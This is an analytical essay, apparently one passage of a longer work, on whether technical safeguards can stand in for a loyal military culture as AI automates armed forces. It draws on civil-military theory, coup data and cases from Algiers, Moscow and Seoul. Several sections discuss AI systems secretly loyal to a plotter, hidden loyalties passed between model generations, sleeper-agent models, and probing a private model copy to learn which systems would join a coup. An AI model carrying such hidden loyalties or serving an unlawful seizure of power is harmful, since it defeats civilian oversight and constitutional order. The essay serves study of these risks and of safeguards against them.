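# Whether technical safeguards can replace a loyal military culture in automated armed forces

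## Civilian control and what changes when machines replace soldiers

Civilian control of the military is the rule that lawful, normally elected, civilian authorities decide whether and how a state uses armed force. Governments need this rule because an army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it. Kohn (1997), in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, describes keeping soldiers subordinate to political authority as one of the oldest problems of government, and thinks republics and democracies are especially exposed to it. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asked how a military can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, still called this the central concern of the field, and mentioned the force's size as well as its obedience.

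A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by force or the threat of force. In the familiar kind, military officers move against a government. In a self-coup, the person seizing power already holds office and uses the state's own force to escape legal limits, for example by sending troops to close the legislature or by staying on after losing an election. The definition of civilian control includes the word "lawful" because an army that obeyed every order from a president would offer no protection against a self-coup. A president's unlawful order to send troops into parliament is not an exercise of civilian control, even though the president is a civilian.

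A loyal military culture is a large part of what stands in the way of such an order. It consists of shared habits and beliefs that lead members of a force to serve the constitutional order rather than a person or faction, and to expect their colleagues to do the same. It is easy to confuse with discipline and personal loyalty, which armies also have.

Soldiers' loyalty to their commander can look just like loyalty to the constitution for as long as the commander behaves well. In March 1783 the American War of Independence was effectively over, Congress had done nothing about the pensions it had promised its officers, and anonymous letters were going round the army's camp at Newburgh, New York. One of them threatened that the army would refuse to disband. *Collections*, a blog essay on American civil-military relations, stresses that a faction in Congress had encouraged the officers, hoping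 that the army's anger would win it powers that it could not win by argument. George Washington walked unexpectedly into the officers' meeting, appealed to their honour, and put on a pair of spectacles, remarking that he had gone grey and nearly blind in his country's service. The conspiracy collapsed, and the meeting affirmed its confidence in Congress. That was a victory for civilian rule, but the officers were surely moved in part by their devotion to Washington himself. A different general could have used that devotion to take power. The essay points out that letting disaffected officers meet so that they could vote their general supreme power was already a well-known trick.

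Discipline is the habit of carrying out orders promptly and well, but it doesn't determine whose orders soldiers follow. The German officer corps of the early twentieth century had a reputation as the most professional in the world. *Collections* charges that it later acquiesced and then actively helped while one political faction seized power, overturned democratic government and killed a large part of the citizenry.

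### Three accounts of why soldiers obey

The German case is a problem for the best-known theory of civilian control, which Samuel Huntington set out in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington distinguished two ways of keeping an army subordinate. Under subjective control, the army answers to a particular group of civilians, such as a party or the adherents of an ideology, because it shares their politics. Under objective control, it answers to civilian authority as a whole because its officers are professionals. Politicians let officers decide matters of military expertise, and officers in return stay out of politics and leave the basic decisions on foreign and military policy to the politicians. The scheme is attractive because it limits the army's political power without reducing its ability to fight.

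Critics usually object that Huntington's argument is circular. *Agency Theory*, an essay that reviews these theories with African democracies in mind, observes that he defines objective control by professionalism, and professionalism by voluntary submission to civilian control. *Collections* makes the same objection, adding that war colleges, career paths and a corporate identity do not reliably produce the belief that soldiers should serve the state. *Agency Theory* suggests that Huntington can be rescued by reading him as describing a bargain in which the military gets autonomy in exchange for obedience. Even so, his theory fits the Cold War poorly. He thought the United States would have to become a conservative republic to prevail, but American society grew more liberal. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the Ashbrook Center's review of Feaver's later work, reports that American civilians did not even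 adopt objective control during those decades, by many of the indicators Huntington had thought critical.

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, placed the restraint elsewhere. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that the line between war and peace was blurring and that armies were turning into something like constabularies. Soldiers in such a force have to be politically aware, and they have to absorb many of the values of the society they serve. This is the citizen-soldier, who does not turn on his society because he is still part of it. (Some writers label this view "subjective control" too, which invites confusion with Huntington's term. Sharing the values of a whole society is a different matter from sharing those of its ruling party.)

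Feaver criticizes both men for explaining obedience by what officers believe about themselves and saying little about how civilians control an army from day to day. His own account, in *Armed Servants* (2003), borrows the principal-agent model from economics, in which an employer (the principal) relies on an employee (the agent) who knows more about the job and wants somewhat different things. Civilians are the principal, and they decide how closely to monitor the military. Officers then decide whether to work, which means doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or to shirk. Even a general who energetically pursues a goal that the government did not choose is shirking, and so is a staff that inflates the cost of an operation it would rather avoid. The choice depends on how far officers' preferences already overlap with those of civilians, whether officers expect to be caught,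 and whether they expect to be punished if they are.

Civilian monitoring of the military ranges from mild to intrusive. Civilians can choose carefully whom they recruit and promote. They can rely on outsiders with an interest in watching, such as the press, rival services or conscripts, whom Feaver calls fire alarms. They can also hold audits and public hearings, or take a task away from the military altogether. According to the Ashbrook Center's review, monitoring tends to be less intrusive when it takes more money or effort. Punishments include budget cuts, forced retirement and courts martial.

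Feaver also saw the weak point in this, which is that an army has the guns, and attempts to punish armies have set off coups. Other users of the theory mostly assume that the principal can punish. Feaver thought this power depended on the military's willingness to accept punishment, and he doubted that his theory would apply without modification where that willingness is missing. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that outsiders such as the African Union can do some of the punishing, though it admits that the Union's action against Mauritania did not reverse the 2005 coup there.

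The three accounts recommend quite different policies, but all assume that soldiers are willing to be restrained. Huntington needs officers who accept a bargain, Janowitz needs soldiers who feel themselves to be citizens, and Feaver, who tried to avoid relying on such attitudes, still needs an army that will let a court martial proceed. *Collections* argues more generally that laws and institutions restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to be restrained.

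### What goes when the soldiers go

In an automated force, AI systems do most of the work that soldiers and staff officers do now. Only the people who command and maintain the force have to agree to what it does.

A drone is close to the ideal agent in Feaver's theory. It has no career or unpaid pension, and it does not exaggerate threats to protect its budget. Its orders and movements can be recorded with almost no effort, which makes intrusive monitoring easy. Drones also could not start a mutiny of the Newburgh kind. Automation can therefore strengthen civilian control in some ways, because soldiers have caused most of the trouble that the theories set out to explain.

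But agency theory looks for betrayal by the agent. In a self-coup the principal is the one who betrays, and then the capacity to shirk is what the constitution depends on. For ordinary policy Feaver's school prefers even foolish obedience to enlightened shirking, with good reason, since elected governments have a right to make mistakes. An order to close the legislature falls outside that preference. Human soldiers who receive it have several ways to spoil it:

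- They can refuse outright, which leaves the commander to find someone else.
- They can stall, by asking for written confirmation or mislaying the trucks, while courts and legislators find out what is going on.
- They can leak the plan before it begins.
- They can desert, and a force that melts away cannot hold a capital.

The person planning the coup has to worry about all of these beforehand, and so does each officer he tries to recruit, who must guess what the others will do. If machines that simply execute valid commands replace the soldiers, these worries mostly disappear, and so does some human variety. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article that extends Feaver's theory, argues that each of the four American services interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. A plotter therefore has four different institutions to win over, while thousands of machines running copies of one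 model might amount to a single institution.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) stated this worry most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They call human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Their examples include soldiers who refused to assist in coups and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior American justice officials would not carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss a special prosecutor. They add that even dictators have needed other people, and name three ways advanced AI could remove that need.

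The plainest risk is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. In one scenario from Davidson and his co-authors, tension with a rival power is rising and military officials are buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should have the robots' obedience. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. This scenario is more believable than most of its kind because nobody needs to have been planning a coup when the robots were ordered. Davidson and his co-authors also expect pressure to build machines that respect the law. But they worry that leaders can use their real authority to demand obedience, that a crisis weakens scrutiny, and that the right behaviour is hard to specify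 when, for instance, two branches of government disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also have less context than a soldier would, and be easier to deceive about it.

The next risk they describe is hidden loyalty, a disposition that someone deliberately builds into an AI system and conceals so that it serves someone other than its lawful commanders. A company's chief executive could tell an AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass it to the next until it reached models used by the armed forces. In April 2025 they judged that any deception developers could train into models would be basic and easy to discover, and they allowed that detection would improve along with concealment. They cite existing "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it, to show that the idea is more than speculation.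 These experiments don't show that a hidden loyalty could survive military acceptance tests, so this part of the diagnosis relies more on forecasts than the part about open loyalty to a leader.

The remaining risk is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves. They might use them to design weapons without engineers who could blow the whistle, find holes in constitutional law, or break into a fleet of military robots that somebody else has built. A plotter would not need the whole fleet. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A largely human army with one sizeable automated branch might therefore already be vulnerable.

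All of this assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in planning, weapons design and cyber attack, well beyond what existed when they wrote. They also propose safeguards, but concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He wants democracies to have strong AI-enabled defences and accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses. His main fear about those weapons, which The Decoder's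 *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* also highlights, is that there may be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people might run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that oversight may have to involve branches of government other than the executive. In March, Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026) reported that he contrasted such an army with today's forces, whose human soldiers work within discipline, ethics and norms.

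Amodei has a stake in this debate. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have accused his company, Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers to obtain regulation that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic also sells to the military he is warning about, and fell into dispute with the Pentagon over the terms. Still, the argument about fingers on the button depends only on the premise that machines can do the work, not on who makes it. How close machines are to doing that work can be assessed separately.

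### How far military automation has gone

Armed forces in 2026 are still mostly made of people. Amodei wrote in January that the drone war in Ukraine was not yet fully autonomous and showed only a tiny fraction of what more powerful AI might make possible. Work on further automation is well under way, however. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reported in March that SpaceX was competing in a secret Pentagon challenge to build autonomous drone swarms that take spoken commands. It also described Purpose Built Attritable Systems, an American army programme for buying drones in very large numbers ("attritable" means cheap enough to lose). A swarm that one person directs by voice is a modest version of what Amodei fears, because that operator takes the place of a unit of soldiers.

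Automation has also begun in military staff work. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million for AI in national security, and its model Claude was running on classified networks through partners including the software company Palantir and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An illegal operation would need analysts, planners and military lawyers, any of whom might object or tell someone. If AI takes over their work first, some of this human restraint could disappear before any robot soldier exists, and with less public debate than a robot soldier would cause.

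### The question, and a way to measure it

Some people who accept this diagnosis propose restoring the lost restraint with technical safeguards. These are devices, code or trained behaviours that prevent or record a use of force without relying on the goodwill of the person giving the order. Examples include cryptographic keys held by several officials, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and an AI system that refuses unlawful orders whoever gives them. The question is whether such safeguards can do for an automated force what a loyal military culture does for a human one, and above all whether they can restrain the people at the top, who have the most authority over the safeguards.

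One workable way to compare a loyal military culture with a cryptographic safeguard is by the smallest sufficient group, meaning the fewest people whose cooperation is enough to use the force illegally. Cooperation includes standing aside, so anyone with a real veto counts, because the plotters need that person to give it up. People whose objections would not affect the outcome are not counted.

Even a small successful coup takes a few battalions of several hundred soldiers each, so a great many people have to go along with it, whether from conviction, from fear or because their officers have lied to them. An imagined drone fleet of equal strength might obey one commander and need two technicians to keep it running, in which case three people would be enough. Engineers could add a lock that opens only when four of seven judges and legislators turn their keys. On paper, the plotters would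 then need seven people, including four keyholders. But if one of the technicians could rewrite the software that checks the keys, the commander and the two technicians would again be enough.

The count is of little use without some account of how easily a plotter could recruit, replace, frighten or deceive the people in it. Seven strangers from rival parties are much harder to assemble than seven people who owe their jobs to the same president. In an automated force, the people counted include the custodians who hold the keys, maintain the software, keep the logs or train the models.

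## How a loyal military culture stops a coup

A coup plotter has to recruit people before he can show them that the coup will succeed. Anyone he approaches may refuse, delay or report him, and a loyal military culture makes each of these responses more likely.

How much a unit's refusal hurts a coup plotter depends on how much he needs that unit. Davidson and colleagues mention a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that needed only 60 troops. A thousand other soldiers could have refused to join without making any difference, unless they had also been willing to fight the plotters. Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army*, observes that staying in the barracks can be as influential as leaving them. Staying can help either side, because the unit is neither joining the coup nor defending the government.

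Delay works against coups because they are short. It is also the safest kind of disobedience, since a commander can't easily tell a faked breakdown from a real one.

Officers who leak a plot can stop a coup before it begins. Suppose a plotter needs twenty officers, and each one he approaches has a one-in-ten chance of reporting him, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports him is about one in eight.

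An officer who believes that his colleagues would refuse orders, stall or leak the plan will expect a coup to fail, so he has a good reason to stay out of it even if he has no scruples of his own. Creating this expectation is probably the most important thing a loyal military culture does.

### Coups as coordination games

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, centred his theory in *Seizing Power* (2014) on such expectations. He argues that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game as a situation in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" and so chooses by guessing what they will do. Edward Luttwak's earlier handbook on coups treated them as something like battles, which the faster and better-informed side wins. Other writers compared them to elections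 among officers, in which each side tries to win over the undecided.

Officers want to be on the winning side partly because they fear for their careers. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says they also dread a civil war. He cites Spain, where a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed led to a long and bloody conflict. Some officers back a side they dislike because it seems to be winning and they want the matter over.

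Singh drew on a list of all the coup attempts he could identify between 1950 and 2000, and on detailed studies of seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. He interviewed participants in Ghana at length. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of them told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took.

A game like this can have more than one stable outcome. Soldiers may defend a government they detest, or obey a junta they detest, because each expects the others to arrest anyone who moves against it. A plotter has to change everyone's expectations at about the same time, which is why plotters so often try to seize the radio station first. In an interview reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that an officer must hear the claim of victory and also know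 that the others have heard it. A social media post doesn't work, because a unit commander can't tell who else has read it and because coups happen in hours. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another technique from Singh's book. The plotter gathers the top commanders, announces that they have all agreed to the coup, and waits. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for consent.

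In a loyal culture, soldiers come to expect loyalty from one another years before any plotter can go on air and try to convince them that a coup will succeed. Singh describes norms in a similar way, as existing partly in each person's head and partly in what people expect of one another because of them. Coup leaders now tend to deny that they are carrying out a coup and claim to be defending democracy, even when they are strongest. Singh takes this as a sign that they worry about what others will think.

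A country's history of coups also shapes these expectations. Singh finds that countries with past coup attempts are more likely to have new ones. If the last coup succeeded, an officer has some reason to think that this one will too, and that his colleagues think the same.

Self-coups fit the theory less well. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) reproduces Singh's definition, which counts an event as a coup attempt only if some part of the security forces acts with intent to overthrow the government. A president who sends troops against the legislature already heads the government. The soldiers still have to guess what their colleagues will do, but resisting is harder when the order comes from the president. If a colonel ordered them to parliament, they would ordinarily ask who authorised him. They are used to obeying the president, so to resist they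 have to expect one another to break that habit.

### What an oath is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference a norm can make. Suppose an officer values backing a coup at 2 if it succeeds, perhaps because he is promoted, and at −4 if it fails, because he goes to prison. He values resisting the coup at −2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that it succeeds.

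- Backing the coup is worth 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which comes to 6*p* − 4.
- Resisting it is worth −2*p*.
- Backing is better when 6*p* − 4 is greater than −2*p*, which means when *p* is above 0.5.

Now suppose that the officer has sworn an oath to the constitution and takes it seriously, so that joining lowers his payoff by a further 2 however the coup turns out. Backing it is then worth 6*p* − 6, and the threshold rises to 0.75. He will still join if he feels sure enough of success, and would refuse whatever the odds only if breaking the oath lowered his payoff by at least 4. This fits Singh's remark that even sincerely held norms give way unless they are extremely strong, like a taboo.

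Harsher punishment deters an officer less than an oath of equal weight. If the punishment for failure rises from 4 to 6 and he feels bound by no oath, his threshold rises only to 0.6. He doesn't expect a government he has helped overthrow to punish him, but breaking an oath would trouble him whether the coup succeeded or failed.

The bigger effect comes from officers knowing that their colleagues also take the oath seriously. Suppose a hundred officers have heard different rumours, so that their estimates of a coup's chance of success range evenly from 0 to 1. Without an oath, an officer joins if his estimate is above 0.5, so 50 join. If each officer takes his own oath seriously but thinks the others don't, he needs an estimate above 0.75, so 25 join. If they all then learn that the others take it seriously too, each expects half as many colleagues to join as before. If each officer therefore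 halves his estimate of success, the highest estimate is 0.5 and nobody joins. Even an officer who doesn't care about his oath stays out, because he would still need an estimate above 0.5.

Real officers will not halve their estimates so neatly. But as long as a coup's success depends on how many officers join, anything that makes others less likely to join also makes each officer less likely to. Conversely, if a plotter can convince the hundred that the oath has become a formality, much of the protection can disappear in a morning, even if none of them has changed his mind about the constitution.

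### Does belief matter?

Orbach, a historian who has studied coups in Germany and Japan, accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, and his sample starts in 1950, after several important coup attempts. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. Both the plotters and their enemies assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow the generals while Hitler lived. When the radio announced that he had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert it. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the centre of the city, and some undecided officers leaned towards them. Their cause became hopeless when the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down, because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine.

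These examples fit the coordination account better than Orbach allows. A German officer who despised Hitler still had to take into account the men who worshipped him, much as the cynic among the hundred officers had to take into account those who kept their oaths. Widely shared belief is an obvious source of what officers expect of each other. In the German case, the mechanism protected a dictator in 1944, because it protects whatever a force is loyal to.

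A 1967 coup attempt in Ghana is harder to explain with Singh's argument. The plotters gained control of the messaging and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, concludes that loyalty mattered more than coordination in this case. That seems right, because expectations explain why most officers wait but don't fully explain why a few act first.

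### Algiers, April 1961

In early 1961, after nearly seven years of war, President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would negotiate with the Algerian nationalists. France had about 500,000 soldiers in Algeria and very few at home, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *French citizens and soldiers nonviolently defend against Algerian putsch, 1961*. On 21 April several generals who wanted to keep Algeria French began a putsch there, but they needed aircraft to threaten Paris.

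*Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, a historical article on radio in the war, recounts that both sides appealed directly to the soldiers. On 23 April de Gaulle ordered the army and its conscripts to disobey the putschists. Marxists Internet Archive's *History Archive*, a chronology of the war, adds that he told them to sabotage their arms. Soldiers in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and people copied the speech into leaflets. On 24 April, ten million workers in France held a one-hour strike. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria, while others pretended that their aircraft had broken down. Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the putschists' orders, and many generals took neither side. By 26 April the putsch had failed, and the rebels withdrew with a regiment of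 Foreign Legion paratroopers to Zéralda, 30 kilometres from Algiers.

The pilots mattered far out of proportion to their number. The generals could not attack Paris without enough of them to fly the troops there, and had no time to train replacements.

De Gaulle resisted the plot with the method that Singh recommends to plotters. A conscript who heard his broadcast knew that men in other barracks were hearing the same order. The norm was clear enough, since an elected president outranks his generals. But the conscripts also had a personal interest in obeying him, because he was trying to end the war that kept them in Algeria. Nobody can say how many would have stayed in barracks for the constitution alone. The generals who waited to see what happened seem similar to the officers Singh met in Ghana. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, credits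 the victory to the small radio as well as passive resistance. De Gaulle was lucky in his timing, because ten years earlier the conscripts would hardly have had such radios, and the generals could more easily have controlled what they heard.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. The top military officers supported the coup, according to Rabinowitz's review, so its failure is a puzzle for anyone who thinks the stronger side wins.

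Boris Yeltsin, president of the Soviet Union's Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the parliament building in Moscow and called on the crowd to resist. His supporters spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that officers and soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. Orbach, following Singh, calls this misinformation, because the junta was much stronger than its opponents. But the plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey them. They cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

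The plotters expected the decisive refusal and never tested whether it would come. This makes Moscow the clearest case of expectations stopping a coup, but poor evidence of how loyal the army was. After a coup fails, officers have every reason to say they would have refused. It is also unclear which norm they would have been following. Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) describes Yeltsin as an alternative source of legitimacy, which suggests that soldiers were choosing between rival leaders more than upholding a rule that everyone accepted. Self-interest is easier to see, since nobody wants to order an assault on a crowded parliament for a side that is about to lose. The plotters also helped Yeltsin a great deal by carelessly leaving him free to reach the tank.

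A false belief that soldiers will refuse thus protects a government as well as a true one, for as long as nobody checks.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea is the closest case to the self-coup that automation might make easier. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose liberal opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law on television. Shortly beforehand, he had called 11 cabinet members to his office. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, have since testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree. The cabinet lifted it within hours of its announcement.

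The lawmakers' defiance is the easiest part to see, but heavily armed soldiers should have been able to keep them out of the Assembly building, and their failure is hard to explain unless many of them were not trying very hard. That reluctance could matter without any unit changing sides, because soldiers only had to do less than they could have until the Assembly voted. After the vote, everyone in the country knew that the legislature had rejected the decree, and knew that everyone else knew it too.

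The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, finding that his decree lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures. JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* reports that the Seoul Central District Court convicted Han in January 2026 and held that sending troops and police to the Assembly and to election offices was an unlawful use of force. On 19 February the same court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, finding that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). The presiding judge added that sending armed soldiers to parliament by helicopter was itself an act of insurrection, according to the television station KEYT. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that Yoon maintains he used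 his presidential powers lawfully and that a ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027.

Soldiers that night had none of these judgments to guide them, only an order from their commander-in-chief and their own beliefs about sending troops into a parliament. Fear of prosecution may also have discouraged them from obeying, and it will weigh more heavily next time. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports sentences of 15 years for Han and 30 for the former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun, and says an appeals court upheld the former justice minister's conviction for taking part in the insurrection. The judges reasoned that someone with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. Officials who hear of that ruling will find it harder to plead that they were only following orders.

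Yoon's failure was still partly luck, since soldiers who sealed the building sooner or more tightly might have prevented the vote. A force that is mostly loyal to the constitution can also contain a unit loyal to one man, and some armed men did follow Yoon. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly because he had used the presidential security forces to resist arrest weeks after the Assembly impeached him.

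### Which functions need a human being

Software can also refuse orders. A transport aircraft that its software keeps on the ground is as useless to a plotter as one whose pilot has faked engine trouble. But the software needs some way to tell that the order is unlawful. In Algiers the president told the soldiers whom to disobey, whereas in Seoul the president gave the order himself and the courts ruled on it months later.

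Refusal also protects the state only if the plotter needs the forces that refuse. In his AXRP interview, Davidson imagines an automated force in which 10 per cent of the systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The plotter wins because nothing opposes him. In Ghana in 1967, somebody had to arrest the plotters. Engineers could perhaps build machines to do that, but such machines would decide for themselves when to use force in a political dispute, and few governments would want them.

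Open delay is easy to automate, for instance with a fixed wait before any order to deploy troops at home takes effect. The pilots who disguised their delay by reporting false breakdowns avoided a confrontation they might have lost, but no army could rely on weapons that report false faults.

Leaking can be partly automated. A system could send a copy of every order to a court or a legislature, which most lieutenants would be too frightened to do. Someone still has to read the copy and act on it, and if the plotter controls the usual recipients, someone has to think of another one.

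Shaping expectations needs people, but mainly as an audience. A false announcement of victory should not sway a drone, which has no stake in being on the winning side, unless its designers have told it to obey whoever seems to be in charge. The remaining commanders and custodians would still be guessing about one another. If they all know that the machines will refuse to take part in a coup, and know that the others know it, this can discourage them much as a colleague's oath does. A refusal that engineers build in secretly can't discourage anyone in advance, and it stops only the machines that have it, once the coup has begun.

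A plotter can't safely find out in advance what soldiers will do, because a colonel he sounds out may report him. Machines that can refuse orders may lack this protection. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably work out beforehand which AI systems would support it. A plotter with a private copy of the model could try his order on it a thousand times, in different words, without anyone else knowing.

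## How and how often military loyalty fails

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) records 457 coup attempts in 94 states. Of these, 227 succeeded in removing a national leader, an average of nearly four a year. A technical safeguard for an automated force would have to prevent coups more reliably than human loyalty did in that period. How much more reliably depends on what Powell and Thyne counted as a coup and on which armies make a fair comparison.

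### What the coup counts include

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers, or by other members of the state's own elite, to unseat the chief executive. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 deposed Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but they preferred it to judging whether plotters got the government they wanted, because outsiders can seldom tell what that was. Civilians in government also count as perpetrators, since they often start an attempt and find out later whether the army will back them. A list limited to soldiers would miss cases like the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed for lack of military support.

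Powell and Thyne built their list by merging 14 earlier ones and checking 1,259 alleged coups, mostly against press reports. They rejected about two-thirds of these. Some of those rejected were rebel offensives or street protests, and in 171 cases they could not confirm that anything had happened.

The count also excludes plots that never led to an open move, because governments often invent plots to justify repression. That is sensible, but it omits the best result a loyal military culture can produce, which is a plot that collapses because a lieutenant reports it. The even split between success and failure therefore describes only the plots that became attempts, and it makes soldiers look less loyal than they are.

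Powell and Thyne also removed 52 cases in which a leader seized extra power for himself, and this exclusion matters more for automated forces. Their definition leaves out President Alberto Fujimori's self-coup of April 1992, when he closed Peru's Congress with the army's support, because nobody unseated the executive. The best-known coup statistics therefore give no failure rate for self-coups, which automation might make easier than any other kind of coup.

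Many of the armies in the count had no constitutional order to betray. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which rechecks Powell and Thyne's cases, lists 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. In 40 of them, the leader fell but the regime survived. An officer who replaces one junta chief with another has been disloyal, but his case is weak evidence of how well soldiers defend elected government.

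The totals have grown since 2010, but the overall picture has not changed. *Coups in Africa* (Duzor and Williamson, 2023) reports 492 attempts and 245 successes up to October 2023. In December 2025, allAfrica counted 11 successful military takeovers and five failed coups in Africa since 2020. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours in the capital (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). Powell and Thyne expect to revise their data substantially soon, so small differences between these totals don't mean much.

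### Why mature democracies have few coups

Established democracies, where coups are rare, are a better benchmark for most readers of this debate. Davidson and colleagues credit a loyal military culture for this rarity, which fits the coordination account of coups but is hard to separate from other explanations. Powell told Duzor and Williamson that coups have become increasingly limited to the world's poorest countries. Duzor and Williamson also cite work by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, who found that a strong civil society, a government that people regard as legitimate and a past free of coups all predict a lower risk. A country like Denmark has all of these advantages as well as loyal officers, so its lack of coups can't show how much the officers' beliefs contribute.

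Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted were in Europe, but that figure combines democracies and dictatorships, so it doesn't show how common coup attempts are in democracies.

The way a country organises its forces may also make a coup harder. *Collections* says the American Congress repeatedly refused to create a powerful general staff on the German model. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, has no legal power to command troops, and the combat commands report to the civilian secretary of defence. A general who wanted to overthrow the president would have to win over several separate commands, though this protects much less against the president himself.

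Even a record with no successful coups leaves some uncertainty about the risk. Suppose 30 democracies each went 60 years without one, a total of 1,800 country-years. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the annual risk is three divided by the number of trials without a failure, which here is one in 600 per country. The true risk might be far lower, but an automated force would begin with no record, and its builders could not wait 60 years to get one.

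Coup rates for mature democracies also have a selection problem, since people call a democracy mature partly because it has not had a coup. In 1972 many people would have called Chile a mature democracy, but its military seized power the next year.

### How few soldiers a coup needs

When loyalty fails, it usually fails in only part of the army. In 1966, 500 soldiers from a Ghanaian army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. Davidson and colleagues cite three smaller cases from De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020): 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

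Davidson and colleagues date the Gabon coup to 1963 and call it successful, but Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* records it as a failed attempt under 18 February 1964. The plotters arrested President Léon M'ba and set up a provisional government, but French troops put him back in office about two days later. Ruth First, a South African writer who studied African coups, gave Gabon as her example of a foreign power restoring a fallen government. M'ba is also missing from Duzor and Williamson's list of deposed African leaders, which includes the presidents who fell in Dahomey in 1967 and Ghana in 1981. The Gabonese case still shows how few men can seize a capital, and that the soldiers able to stop them may belong to another country.

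The other soldiers in these armies mostly stood aside. Davidson and colleagues list possible reasons, including fear of bloodshed, sympathy for the plotters, confusion about events and inertia. None of these requires disloyalty. For example, a captain who stays in barracks because he doesn't know who is winning may still believe in the constitution.

A coup may not require troop movements. In a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin writes that plotters who can coordinate thoroughly in advance may only have to announce that they have taken power.

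These numbers cover only the soldiers who acted. The smallest sufficient group is larger because it also includes any commander who could have crushed the plotters but did nothing. The true figure for Dahomey is probably well above 60, but nobody knows by how much, because there is little evidence of whether the commanders who did nothing could have won.

### Does professionalism prevent coups?

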